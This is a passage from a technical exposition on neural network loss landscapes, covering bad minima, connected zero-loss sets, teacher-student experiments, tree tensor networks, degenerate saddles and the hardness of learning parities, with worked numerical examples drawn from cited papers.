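The differences can be large in practice. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, trained image classifiers on the correct labels, starting either from random weights or from weights first trained on copies of the images with random labels. A ResNet18 reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 from both starts, but its test accuracy was 84.8% from the random start and 56.0% from the other. With data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and a weight penalty,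 the test accuracies were 94.7% and 94.2%.

Nguyen's theorem does not prove that a zero-loss path joins the good network to the bad one, because these are convolutional ReLU networks. The experiment does show that both can have perfect training accuracy, and that which one results depends on the starting point and the training procedure.

Linear classifiers allow a cleaner test because their zero-error set is connected, since averaging two classifiers that label all the training data correctly gives a third that does too. Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators?*, calculated how test performance varies across this set when there are many more dimensions than examples. For two simple data models, all but an exponentially small fraction of the classifiers perform almost equally well. Over a wide range of settings, gradient descent on the logistic loss consistently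 finds a classifier in that small fraction, one that performs better than the typical classifier. The difference shrinks when the signal in the data is strong, because the typical classifier then performs well too.

Solutions that generalize poorly can be rarer than those that generalize well. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports experiments that added mislabelled examples to the training data. The resulting networks still fitted the original examples but generalized poorly, and the low-loss regions around them had less volume than those that normal training finds. Even mislabelled examples amounting to about 3% of the original data made the regions noticeably smaller. Volume may therefore help explain why training without the mislabelled examples avoids these networks. The linear case shows that volume cannot fully explain which solution training finds, and connectedness does not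 help because it does not distinguish between solutions in the set.

### Zero loss gives no direction

If networks meet Nguyen's conditions and one with a certain goal fits the data exactly, some route leads to it without passing through networks that fit the data worse than the starting network. So we can't rule out training producing a network with that goal on the grounds that every route there passes through worse fits.

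The zero-loss part of such a path still fails the reachability constraint because the gradient there is zero. With squared loss, the gradient is zero on every batch, so SGD on this loss alone stops at the first zero-loss point it reaches. With cross-entropy, the loss never reaches zero and some gradient remains, but the theorem does not guarantee that this gradient points along the connecting path.

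The earlier part of the constructed path has the same property. The prover installs the destination's entire first layer while the loss stays constant, and only then moves the later weights. The path thus assembles a complete set of new features without reducing the loss. This construction doesn't address whether training can build a mechanism before it becomes useful.

For ReLU networks, we can also check directly that gradient flow would not follow the swap in the table. As the previous section described, the squared length of each neuron's incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights stays constant under gradient flow. In stage 1 this difference rises from 0 to 1 for the third neuron, so gradient flow cannot follow that stage on any training data. Nurisso and colleagues caution that larger steps, weight penalties and optimizers such as Adam, which also uses gradients from earlier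 steps, break this rule. Ordinary training can therefore change the difference, but that doesn't mean it would take this particular path.

Şimşek and colleagues also found that training can fail even when the zero-loss copies are connected. They generated data with a four-neuron network and trained wider networks on it from 50 random starts. Only some of the runs reached a global minimum at width 5, where the extra neuron already joins all the copies, while runs at width 45 did so consistently.

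### A weight penalty changes the set

Training often adds a penalty on the squared weights, so the total loss varies across weights that all had zero loss without it. In *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality*, Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2024) proved that for networks with one hidden ReLU layer of width N + 1 and one output, every sublevel set of the penalized loss is still connected, and a path along which the penalized loss never rises leads from any point to any global minimum. For c outputs, they proved that such paths exist at width Nc + 1, which is 500,001 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

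The theorem now guarantees less about the network's behaviour. A network that fits the data exactly but needs large weights is no longer a global minimum, and the loss has to rise along any path to it from a global minimum. The set of minima also shrinks. In the one-input network of Eshima and Yamada, its dimension at a large width m falls from 2m − 2 to m − 2, and the set becomes bounded. With 100 neurons and 200 parameters, the dimension would fall from 198 to 98.

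Even so, more than one function can be optimal under a weight penalty. Kim and colleagues give an example with two training points, x = −√3 and x = √3, both with the correct answer 1. With their penalty, one optimal network returns 0.95 for every x. Another also returns 0.95 at the two training points, but it returns about 0.48 at x = 0, and its output grows without limit on both sides. No path of optimal networks joins these functions when there are two hidden neurons, but a network with three can produce any weighted average of them at the same penalized loss. Kim and colleagues conjecture that a randomly chosen data set would almost never have such ties.

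## Networks that do have bad local minima

The no-bad-valley theorems allow flat bad local minima, and these do occur. ReLU networks with two or more neurons have them for almost every practical data set, whatever the width. Networks with smooth activations can also have them at any width, but the known constructions cover fewer data sets.

### A ReLU network stuck on a straight line

Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, mention a simple example, the loss (1 − ReLU(w))². The loss is 0 at w = 1, but every negative w is a bad local minimum, because the neuron is inactive there and the loss stays at 1 under small changes in w.

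Bad local minima can exist even when every neuron is active on every example, as *Small Nonlinearities in Activation Functions Create Bad Local Minima in Neural Networks* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) shows by construction. The idea works on the data used earlier for the width-N theorem, with inputs 1, 2, 3, correct answers 1, −1, 1, and three ReLU neurons. Suppose each neuron has incoming weight 0 and constant 1, so that it returns 1 for every input, and the output weights are (⅓, 0, 0). The network then returns ⅓ everywhere, and its mean squared error is 8/9, about 0.89.

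An active ReLU neuron outputs its weighted sum unchanged, so while all three neurons are active on the data, the network's three outputs lie on a straight line. A small change in the parameters cannot switch any neuron off, because each weighted sum starts at 1. The line that best fits the data is the flat one at height ⅓, which the network already computes. No small change lowers the loss, so this is a local minimum, and it is a bad one because three ReLU neurons can fit the data exactly.

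The network can still leave this minimum without raising the loss. The third neuron has output weight 0, so its incoming weight and constant can change without affecting the loss. Suppose they move in a straight line until the neuron computes ReLU(x − 2). Halfway along this line, the neuron switches off at x = 1, which marks the edge of the plateau. Past the halfway point, the network can bend its output, and raising the third output weight lowers the loss. If the second neuron also changes, to ReLU(x − 1), then moving the output weights in a straight line to (1, −2, 4) steadily lowers the loss to zero. Gradient descent started at the bad minimum doesn't follow this path, because the gradient there is zero.

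Yun and colleagues proved that, under squared loss, a network with one output and one hidden layer of at least two neurons has infinitely many bad local minima if the training inputs are distinct and no linear function fits the data exactly. These minima have the same loss as the best linear fit. The theorem requires an activation with one slope for positive inputs and a different slope for negative inputs, such as ReLU, leaky ReLU or a function with slopes 1.001 and 1.

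Random initialization is unlikely to put a wide network in this region. If each of 50 neurons independently had an even chance of being active on all the examples, the chance that all 50 were would be less than one in 10¹⁵. Training could still move the weights into the region later.

### Smooth activations

The argument above doesn't apply to the sigmoid and softplus functions, which are not straight anywhere, but their curvature can also create bad local minima. Suppose the inputs are −1, 0, 1, the correct answers are 0, 3, 0, and all neurons use softplus, which curves upward everywhere. As long as all output weights are positive, the network's output also curves upward or is straight, but the data peak in the middle. The best fit with such a shape is a flat line at height 1, where the loss is 2. The network produces this line when its incoming weights are zero and its output weights have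 suitable positive values. Small enough changes keep the output weights positive, so they cannot reduce the loss. The network is therefore at a bad local minimum, however many neurons it has.

Ding and colleagues use a similar idea for networks of any depth. They find a parameter setting from which small changes can move the outputs only in certain directions, then choose the target outputs so that moving in any of these directions doesn't reduce the loss. The table lists the conditions of their theorems and of the theorem by Yun and colleagues. N is the number of examples, d is the input dimension, and "almost all" means all except a set of zero volume.

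| Theorem | Activation | Network | Inputs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Two slopes, with the bend at zero | One hidden layer, at least 2 neurons, one output | All distinct | Any that no linear function fits |
| Ding and colleagues, straight pieces | Straight on some interval | Any depth, every hidden layer wider than the input, exact fit possible | Almost all, with N > d + 1 | Almost all |
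| Ding and colleagues, smooth | Nonzero value, slope and curvature at some point | Any depth and width, at least 2 neurons in the last hidden layer | Almost all, with N ≥ 3 and N > d²/2 + 3d/2 | Some, chosen to suit the inputs |
| Ding and colleagues, sigmoid | Sigmoid | One hidden layer of at least N neurons, one input, one output | Almost all, with N > 5 | A set of positive volume |

The smooth theorem needs many examples. For CIFAR-10 images, N would have to exceed 4.7 million, more than 90 times the size of the training set. The correct answers it covers also form a set of zero volume, so a small random change to them could take the data outside the theorem. The sigmoid theorem removes this restriction on the answers, but only for networks with one input. It still refutes a classical theorem that one-hidden-layer sigmoid networks with at least N neurons have no bad local minima.

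Bad local minima can occur this generally only with three or more examples. Ding and colleagues prove that with one example and one neuron, a continuous activation allows them only if it has a local maximum or minimum where its value is zero. The activation −(z − 1)²/8 from the first section is one of these exceptions. With two examples and two neurons, there are no bad local minima if the activation is analytic, its slope is never zero, and its value at zero is not zero. Ding and colleagues first conjectured that the same would hold for larger data sets, and found the counterexample when their proof failed at three examples.

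### Strict minima and plateaus with exits

A strict bad minimum has lower loss than every nearby point, so it lies at the bottom of its own bad valley, and the width-N theorem excludes it. The minima in the two worked examples are non-strict, because some nearby points have the same loss.

Whether a non-strict minimum can be escaped depends on the whole plateau around it, so it helps to classify sets of minima as well as single points. *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (Petzka and Sminchisescu, 2018) considers the largest connected set of local minima with the same loss. This set is *non-attracting* if, from points arbitrarily close to it, a path along which the loss never increases leads to a loss below the set's. It is *attracting* if every such path that starts close enough to the set and descends as far as it can ends in the set.

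Their illustration is the function x²(1 − y²). Every point with x = 0 and y between −1 and 1 is a local minimum with value 0. Beyond y = 1 the function is negative wherever x is not zero, so a path can follow the line x = 0 at constant value until it passes y = 1, and then descend. Steepest descent doesn't take this path. From (0.1, 0.5), it ends at about (0, 0.503), well short of y = 1.

Petzka and Sminchisescu prove that some deep sigmoid networks with a layer of at least N neurons have non-attracting sets of bad local minima. They also prove that all bad local minima belong to such sets if the loss is squared error, the activation is sigmoid-like and the layers after the wide one never get wider. From a minimum in such a set, as in the one-neuron example from the first section, a path along which the loss never rises leads to a network with lower loss, but no small step lowers the loss.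 A training process that must lower the loss at every step would therefore get stuck there.

They argue that the noise in SGD should eventually move training off a non-attracting plateau. This is plausible for the all-active ReLU example, where the gradients on single examples are nonzero and cancel only on average. The argument fails if every neuron is inactive on every example, because the gradient for the neurons' weights is then zero on every batch.

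Plateaus of this kind also arise when a network gets wider. If we split one neuron into two copies with the same incoming weights and divide its output weight between them, every division gives the same function, so the divisions form a plateau. In the softplus example, take one neuron that returns ½ and has output weight 2. Dividing that weight into 1 and 1 gives a local minimum, but dividing it into 3 and −1 gives a saddle point. From the saddle point, we can lower the loss by giving the second copy a small incoming weight w and the first copy w/3. Their slopes cancel, but the second copy's downward bend is three times as strong as the first copy's upward bend, so the output peaks in the middle, as the data do.

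Ding, Li and Sun classify these plateaus for two-layer networks with smooth activations in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026). Their criterion is an "inner Hessian", which measures how the bending of the split neuron affects the loss when its incoming weights change. If the narrow network is at a bad local minimum, there are three main cases:

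- If bending raises the loss in every direction, the plateau consists of local minima where all shares of the output weight are positive and of saddle points elsewhere.
- If bending lowers it in every direction, there are local minima only where one share is positive and all the others are negative.
- If the effect depends on the direction, every point is a saddle.

Extra width usually makes it possible to escape a bad local minimum, but splitting a neuron whose output doesn't respond to small changes, such as an inactive one, gives only local minima.

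### Students that copy a teacher

Strict bad minima do occur when the network is narrower than the theorems require. Researchers have studied them most closely in teacher–student experiments, in which a fixed "teacher" network supplies the correct answers and a "student" network of the same form learns from them. The inputs are normally distributed and the loss is averaged over all possible inputs, so the number of examples is in effect infinite and the width-N theorem doesn't apply. Zero loss also fixes the student's output on every input, so these experiments can test whether training succeeds but cannot show which of several zero-loss functions it would find.

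Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied teacher networks that sum k ReLU neurons with orthonormal weight vectors. They gave a computer-assisted proof that students of the same width have bad local minima for every k from 6 to 20. They ran gradient descent until it almost stopped at a positive loss, then bounded the gradient, curvature and third derivatives without rounding errors to prove that a true local minimum lay very close to the stopping point.

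In the minimum they found for k = 6, five student neurons nearly match five teacher neurons, and the sixth points largely away from the remaining teacher neuron. The loss there is about 0.025, compared with about 1.02 for the best constant function, so this bad minimum is still a fairly good fit.

Gradient descent often ended at such points. Out of 1,000 random starts, 0.3% failed at k = 6, 34.6% at k = 10 and 94% at k = 20. Adding one student neuron reduced the failures, but 49.1% of runs still failed with 19 teacher and 20 student neurons. With two or more extra neurons, Safran and Shamir found no failures at student widths up to 20.

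Neuron splitting explains part of this improvement. In *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) studied students no wider than their teachers. They proved that if the lengths of the student's weight vectors at a bad minimum add up to at most k, splitting one of its neurons turns the minimum into a saddle point. Every minimum they found in simulations, at widths from 6 to 100, met this condition, and splitting any of its neurons produced a saddle point. They note that the wider network may have new bad minima that do not come from splitting.

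The student-teacher loss has bad local minima, according to Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*. They derived equations for these minima in terms of the overlaps between student and teacher weight vectors. The minima fall into families according to how many student neurons point against the teacher's, and each family has its own loss level. The other neurons adjust to compensate for the reversed ones, which keeps the reversed neurons from turning back. The table shows where 10,000 simulated runs of gradient flow ended for a teacher with 17 neurons. A few runs ended outside the five families in the table at width 17, and more did at width 18.

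| Reversed neurons | Student width 17 | Student width 18 | Student width 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero loss) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

The family of bad minima with one reversed neuron disappears when the network has one extra neuron. Huang and colleagues slightly disturbed the weights at a bad minimum of the narrower network. Gradient descent returned to the minimum, but it moved away if they had first added an idle neuron. Families with two or more reversed neurons persist in the wider network, in forms that adding an idle neuron cannot produce. In a separate comparison at width 19, gradient descent reached zero loss in 77.5% of runs when the output weights were fixed and in 99.48% when it trained them too.

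Adding width does not always remove bad local minima. *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) constructs a teacher with two inputs and three neurons for which students of every width from three up have a bad local minimum. The good results for perpendicular teachers therefore do not extend to all teachers.

### Changing the network to remove bad minima

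Zimmermann and colleagues show that adding a *linear skip connection*, a trainable linear function directly from the inputs to the output, succeeds where extra width fails. Since ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2, a ReLU network is the sum of a part made of absolute values and a linear part. Without the skip connection, the same neurons have to match both parts of the teacher, and a change that improves one match can worsen the other. The skip connection can match the linear part by itself, so the neurons are free to match the absolute-value part.

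A theorem rules out bad local minima with non-negative student output weights when the student is at least as wide as the teacher, the teacher's output weights are positive, and the teacher's weight vectors lie in one plane. It does not cover negative output weights or teachers whose weight vectors span more than two dimensions.

*Elimination of All Bad Local Minima in Deep Learning* (Kawaguchi and Kaelbling, 2020) gives a more general method that works for any architecture. It adds one neuron per output, which contributes a·exp(w·x + b), and adds a penalty λa² to the loss. For any differentiable convex loss, the paper proves that at every local minimum of the enlarged problem, the added neurons contribute nothing and the original network has the lowest loss it can reach. The first part holds because the new loss L satisfies a·∂L/∂a − ∂L/∂b = 2λa² for each added neuron, and both derivatives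 are zero at a local minimum, so a = 0. The values of w and b then have no effect on L. If the original network could reach a lower loss, then for some w and b a small change in a would reduce L, so the point would not be a local minimum.

This guarantee applies only if training arrives at a local minimum, and it may not. Kawaguchi and Kaelbling describe a case in which the network returns 2 on its only training example and the correct answer is 1. The added neuron can supply the missing −1 with a tiny a and a huge exponential. At a = −e⁻¹⁰ and an exponent of 10, the fit is exact and the penalty is only λe⁻²⁰. The bad minimum is gone, but the total loss now keeps falling toward zero as the exponent grows, without ever reaching it, and the original network still returns 2. Kawaguchi and Kaelbling also prove that in some cases the gradient for the original network stays zero whatever the added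 neurons do. They suggest monitoring the size of the added weights to detect this failure.

Their penalty applies only to the added neurons. A penalty on all the weights interferes with the proofs of the no-bad-valley theorems, which repeatedly change idle neurons without increasing the loss. The result of Kim and colleagues in the previous section allows such a penalty, but it has a separate proof.

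A weight penalty can also remove a bad minimum without helping gradient descent. Adding λw² to the one-neuron loss from the start of this section gives (1 − ReLU(w))² + λw². The loss was flat for negative w, but now it falls as w increases towards zero. It keeps falling just past zero, so the only local minimum is the global one, at w = 1/(1 + λ). But if w starts negative and the step size is small, each step of gradient descent multiplies w by the same factor between 0 and 1, so w approaches zero without crossing it and the neuron never becomes active.

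## Deep linear and tree tensor networks: no bad valleys, yet some targets take too long to learn

A *deep linear network*, which has no activation functions, has no bad local minima under squared loss, whatever its depth and width. It multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, so it can compute only linear functions. Tree tensor networks, a newer model, share much of this loss landscape but can also compute logical functions. Gradient descent would take too long to learn some of these functions, even though the landscape has no bad valleys.

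### Linear networks

Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, studied linear networks with one hidden layer, which may be narrower than the input. They proved that, under mild conditions on the data, the squared loss has a single minimum, up to changes in the two weight matrices that preserve their product. Every other point with zero gradient is a saddle.

For example, suppose a network has to reproduce its two inputs through one hidden neuron. The inputs vary independently around zero, the first with variance 4 and the second with variance 1. If the neuron passes on the first input, the loss is 1, the variance of the input it drops, and this is the minimum. If it passes on the second, the loss is 4 and the gradient is also zero. Turning the neuron's direction towards the first input by an angle t lowers the loss to 4 − 3 sin²t, so this point is a saddle.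 With ten inputs and three hidden neurons, there are 120 ways to choose three directions. One gives the minimum and the other 119 give saddles, as do solutions that use fewer than three directions. In *Linear Learning*, a companion paper, Baldi warned that so many saddles could be a problem for simple gradient descent.

Baldi and Hornik asserted without proof that the landscape keeps its main features when more hidden layers are added. In *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, Kawaguchi (2016) proved that every local minimum of a linear network is global for any number of layers of any width, with squared loss and similar conditions on the data. Sun and colleagues describe the results on linear networks as early, though not strong, evidence that practical networks have no bad local minima. Kawaguchi also extended the theorem to ReLU networks, but only by assuming that each path through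 the network switches on and off at random, independently of the inputs and weights. Averaging over this randomness reduces the network to a linear one. Real activations depend on the inputs, and the ReLU plateaus of the previous section show that the conclusion then fails.

Laurent and von Brecht (2017), in *Deep linear neural networks with arbitrary loss*, proved that every local minimum is global for any differentiable convex loss, provided that no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output. *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) outlines the argument. A network with three layers of one weight each illustrates the idea. It multiplies its input by abc, and its loss is f(abc), where f is convex. At a local minimum, the slope in the c direction, ab·f′(abc), must be zero. If a and b are both nonzero, then f′(abc) = 0, and a convex function is lowest where its slope is zero.

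Suppose instead that a = 0. Then changing b and c doesn't affect the loss, so nearby points with b and c nonzero have the same loss and are local minima too. The slope in the a direction at such a point is bc·f′(0), so f′(0) = 0 and the loss is again the lowest possible. The case b = 0 works the same way. For matrices, full rank takes the place of "nonzero".

### Saddles without downward curvature

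Depth makes the saddles worse. The gradient is zero at a saddle, so the second derivatives determine how quickly the loss can fall nearby. Kawaguchi proved that with two weight matrices, every saddle has a direction in which the surface curves downward. With three or more, some saddles have no such direction. For example, the loss (abc − 1)² = 1 − 2abc + a²b²c² has second derivatives that are all zero at the origin. Increasing a, b and c together from there still lowers the loss, but only roughly in proportion to the cube of the distance from the origin.

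The table extends this example to other depths. Its last column shows how long gradient flow takes to raise all the weights from 0.01 to 0.5. Time here is the number of steps times the step size.

| Weights multiplied | Downward curvature at the origin | Largest fall in loss within distance 0.1 | Time from 0.01 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 0.01 | 2 |
| 3 | No | 0.0004 | 49 |
| 4 | No | 0.00001 | 2,500 |
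| 10 | No | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁴ |

Starting ten times closer to the saddle adds only a constant to the escape time with two weights, but multiplies it by 10⁸ with ten weights. Saddles without downward curvature are called *degenerate*.

A weight penalty can turn such a saddle into a bad local minimum. An example is the loss (abc − 1)² + (λ/3)(a² + b² + c²). Near the origin, the penalty grows with the square of the distance, while the fit improves only with its cube, so the origin is a local minimum for every positive λ. At λ = 0.3, the loss is 1 at the origin but about 0.29 near a = b = c = 0.96. Kamber and Parhi's formula for the best product shows that the origin becomes the global minimum only once λ exceeds about 1.19.

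In linear networks, this flatness comes mainly from depth, and larger starting weights avoid it. The targets are easy, since ordinary least squares finds the best linear function directly. Linear networks therefore cannot show how a landscape without bad valleys behaves when the target is hard. Furman and colleagues proposed tree tensor networks to study that case.

### From products to logical formulas

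The product (x, y) ↦ xy is linear in each variable when the other is fixed, but not linear in both together. A node in a tree tensor network is a more general map of this kind. It receives one or more lists of numbers, and each of its outputs is a weighted sum of all the products that take one entry from each list. For the lists (u₁, u₂) and (v₁, v₂), these products are u₁v₁, u₁v₂, u₂v₁ and u₂v₂, so a node with two outputs has eight trainable weights.

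The nodes form a tree in which each node passes its outputs to a single parent and each input enters at only one place. If every node has only one incoming list, the nodes are matrices, the tree is a chain, and the model is a deep linear network.

To compute with logical values, Furman and colleagues represent 0 by the list (1, 0) and 1 by (0, 1). A node then computes AND if its outputs are

(u₁v₁ + u₁v₂ + u₂v₁, u₂v₂),

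because the second output is 1 only when both inputs represent 1. An XOR node, which indicates whether two bits differ, outputs

(u₁v₁ + u₂v₂, u₁v₂ + u₂v₁).

The node can compute any other two-input gate with different values for its eight weights. A tree of such nodes can therefore compute any formula in which each variable appears once, such as (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄). For the bits 1, 1, 1, 0, the first AND node returns (0, 1), the second returns (1, 0), and the OR node returns (0, 1), which represents 1.

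The parity of n bits, which indicates whether the number of ones is odd, takes n − 1 XOR nodes. For 32 bits, the network has 31 nodes and 248 weights. For a width-N theorem to apply to a training set of all 2³² inputs, the network would need more than four billion neurons.

### The landscape theorems

Furman and colleagues assume that some setting of the weights computes the target exactly. The loss is the squared error averaged over all possible inputs, called the *population loss*, so no question of unseen inputs arises. They prove three results:

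- Every local minimum is global if its weights have the smallest sum of squares among all settings that compute the same function. They call such a setting *minimum-norm*.
- From every point with positive loss, a path along which the loss never rises leads to a lower loss.
- Every point with zero gradient and positive loss is *rank-deficient*, which means that some node uses fewer independent directions than one of its connections can carry.

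They checked the first and third results in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, using AI models to write the formal versions. In the process, they found and fixed one gap, for a target that is zero everywhere.

The first result needs its minimum-norm condition. In a counterexample from the paper, the inputs are three lists x, y and z of three numbers each, and the target is x₁y₁z₁ + x₂y₂z₂ + x₃y₃z₃. Each list passes through its own 3 × 3 matrix, and a central node combines the results. The network computes the first two terms correctly, but the matrices discard x₃, y₃ and z₃. Six further weights in the central node have no effect because they multiply products that involve a discarded entry.

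To produce the missing term, all three matrices must pass some of the discarded entries. If they pass a small amount ε, the missing term grows by at most order ε³, but the six idle weights create unwanted terms of order ε. These unwanted terms raise the squared error by order ε², while the missing term lowers it by at most order ε³, so the point is a bad local minimum.

A path out does exist. It starts by setting the six idle weights to zero, which leaves the output unchanged and reduces the sum of squared weights from 14 to 8, the minimum for this function. Raising one weight in each matrix and one in the central node together from 0 to t then adds t⁴x₃y₃z₃ to the output, and half the total squared error becomes ½(1 − t⁴)². This falls to zero at t = 1, but at t = 0.1 it has fallen by only 0.0001.

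The general proof works the same way, using a connected group of N nodes with unused capacity and changing each of them by an amount proportional to t. Changing only some of them has no effect, because their unchanged neighbours do not pass on the new signal. Changing all N adds a term proportional to tᴺ to the output, which the prover chooses to reduce the error. The path therefore starts flatter when N is larger.

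Gradient flow preserves the minimum-norm property, so training that starts at a minimum-norm point stays in the set where the first theorem applies. An ordinary random start is not exactly minimum-norm. Furman and colleagues show that a weight penalty removes the discrepancy exponentially fast, but the penalty also changes the loss, and their theorem covers only the unpenalized loss. The penalized example (abc − 1)² + (λ/3)(a² + b² + c²) is a chain, and therefore a tree tensor network, but it has a bad local minimum at the origin, which is a minimum-norm point.

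### Why gradient descent cannot learn every parity

Suppose the target is the parity of some unknown subset of n bits. A tree tensor network with two numbers per connection can represent all 2ⁿ possible targets, but gradient descent cannot learn them all in a number of steps polynomial in n. Furman and colleagues derive this from a theorem by Michael Kearns about learners that use *statistical queries*. Such a learner asks for the average of some quantity over all inputs and gets an answer that may be off by a small tolerance. Gradient descent on the population loss fits this description because each entry of the gradient is an average over all inputs.

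Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. A single bounded quantity can't correlate noticeably with many mutually uncorrelated functions. If the quantity lies between −1 and 1 and the tolerance is τ, its average can depend on the target by more than τ for at most 1/τ² parities. The same answer is valid for all the others, so one query rules out at most 1/τ² parities.

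For 64 bits there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ parities. With a tolerance of 0.001, each query rules out at most a million of them, so the learner may need about 18 trillion queries. Training a tree with 504 weights takes 504 queries per step, so this is about 37 billion steps. Each additional bit roughly doubles the number of steps.

The argument depends on the tolerance and does not apply to gradients of unlimited precision. Furman and colleagues cite a similar result for SGD with limits on precision and batch size. The theorem also concerns the class of parities as a whole, and some parities are easy to learn. For example, there are only 2,016 parities of two bits out of 64, so a learner could try them all. Even the hard parities are easy to learn by solving linear equations modulo 2, which identifies the subset from little more than n random examples.

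### How flat the parity saddle is

Furman and colleagues suggest that degenerate saddles may make such targets hard to learn. Their example is the parity of all n bits, where n is a power of two, at the point where every weight in the tree equals ½. The network then returns (½, ½) for every input, favouring neither answer. They describe the network at this point as having "halfway" learned the target.

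At this point, the output of each node at the edge of the tree does not depend on the two bits the node receives. If even one of these nodes stays unchanged, the network's output cannot depend on that node's two bits, and a function that does not depend on every bit is uncorrelated with the full parity. The root node must change too, so the loss can fall only through a product of at least n/2 + 1 small changes. Within distance r of this saddle, the loss can fall by at most C·r^(n/2 + 1), where C is a constant that the paper does not calculate. In the paper's terms, the saddle has order at least n/2.

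For n = 32, the exponent is 17. At distance 0.1, the loss can fall by at most C × 10⁻¹⁷, compared with an amount proportional to 10⁻² at an ordinary saddle. Furman and colleagues conjecture that the true exponent is n − 1, which would lower the bound to C′ × 10⁻³¹, where C′ is a different constant. They checked the conjecture numerically for 4 and 8 bits.

The region of low slope also extends far beyond the saddle. If all the weights move in a straight line from ½ to the values of the XOR nodes, the loss for 32 bits is (1 − s³¹)²/8, where s is the fraction of the distance covered.

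| Fraction of the distance covered | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 − 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.9 | 0.116 |
| 0.99 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0 |

In 32-bit floating point, the loss at the midpoint is indistinguishable from the loss at the start. Yet the loss strictly decreases along the whole line, so the path satisfies the reachability constraint, which sets no minimum improvement per step. A path can therefore satisfy the constraint and still be useless to gradient descent.

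Noise in SGD might help the network leave such a saddle, since there is no barrier to cross. It helps much less in a bad valley, where, under common simplifying assumptions, the expected escape time grows like exp(Δ/ε), with Δ the height of the barrier and ε the strength of the noise. When Δ is ten times ε, this factor is about 22,000, and halving ε raises it to about 485 million. SGD avoids these waits in landscapes without bad valleys, but at a degenerate saddle the noise would still have to move many nodes in a coordinated way before the gradient became useful.

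None of this proves that the saddle causes the difficulty. The theorem on parities concerns an unknown subset of bits, while the saddle belongs to one known target. Furman and colleagues also do not show that training from a random start comes near the saddle. They do show that claim 4 can fail even when claim 2 from the first section holds and claim 1 holds at every minimum-norm point. Claim 3 also fails in some of these networks, such as the two-node chain with loss (ab − 1)² from the first section.

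### How far this carries over to neural networks

Furman and colleagues present tree tensor networks as a toy model and their main result as a proof of existence. They conjecture that hard targets produce degenerate saddles more generally. They note that if nodes can copy their inputs, tree tensor networks become equivalent to neural networks with an activation that multiplies pairs of signals. They leave extending the theorems to that case for future work.

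The absence of bad local minima is the result least likely to carry over to ordinary networks. Bad local minima can appear if the network cannot represent the target exactly, if the loss is not squared error, or if the connections form a ring instead of a tree. Ordinary networks reuse their inputs many times, so their connections do not form a tree, and language models train on cross-entropy instead of squared error.

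The statistical-query hardness result also applies to ReLU networks whose width is proportional to n, because they can represent every parity. The result concerns error over all inputs, not the loss on a finite training set. Convergence proofs show that a very wide network can fit a finite sample of parity labels in feasible time, but it can do so without predicting the labels of other inputs.

As in the teacher–student experiments, zero loss fixes the output on every input, so we cannot use this model to learn which of several goals training would produce. But the model is relevant to whether training can assemble a mechanism from several parts.

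The answer depends on whether some parts reduce the loss before the rest are in place. The formula (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄) is true for 5/8 of the inputs with x₁ = 1 but only 1/4 of those with x₁ = 0. A network that responds to x₁ alone therefore predicts better than one that ignores all four bits, so training can learn the formula gradually. For the parity of 32 bits, a network that uses only 31 of them does no better than guessing.

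## Initialization size: networks whose end point can be computed

Mathematicians have proved where gradient descent ends for some very wide networks. If the starting weights are large enough, they barely change in relative terms during training, and a formula gives the trained network's output on every input, including inputs outside the training data. If the weights start smaller, the hidden neurons change as the network learns. Most theorems about this case show that training reaches the lowest loss, but not which function the network learns. A model with four parameters can behave in either way, depending on the size of its starting weights.

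### One training example and four parameters

*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) analyses a linear model with squared parameters. With two inputs, the model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ = u₁² − v₁² and w₂ = u₂² − v₂², and training adjusts u₁, v₁, u₂ and v₂. Suppose the only training example is x = (1, 2) with correct answer 1. The loss is then (w₁ + 2w₂ − 1)², which is zero everywhere on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 1.

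The slope of the loss in the u₁ direction is 4u₁ times the prediction error, and the other three slopes have the same form. All four are zero only if the prediction is correct or all the parameters are zero. At that second point the loss is 1. The loss falls as u₁ moves away from zero and rises as v₁ does, so the point is a saddle and the landscape has no bad local minimum.

Every sublevel set is also connected. From any point, we can lengthen or shorten the vector (u₁, u₂) until the prediction is exactly 1, which never raises the loss. We can then shrink v₁ and v₂ to zero while shortening (u₁, u₂) to keep the prediction at 1. This path ends on the ellipse u₁² + 2u₂² = 1 with both v's at zero. Since the ellipse is a single closed curve, we can connect any two points of a sublevel set by a path through the ellipse that stays in the set. Claims 1 to 3 from the first section therefore hold.

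Now let all four parameters start at the same positive value α, so that the first prediction is 0. Under gradient flow, each parameter grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size, to the remaining error and to the input it multiplies. The result is u₁ = α·exp(A/2), v₁ = α·exp(−A/2), u₂ = α·exp(A) and v₂ = α·exp(−A), where A is eight times the error accumulated over time. Subtracting the squares gives

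w₁ = 2α² sinh(A) and w₂ = 2α² sinh(2A),

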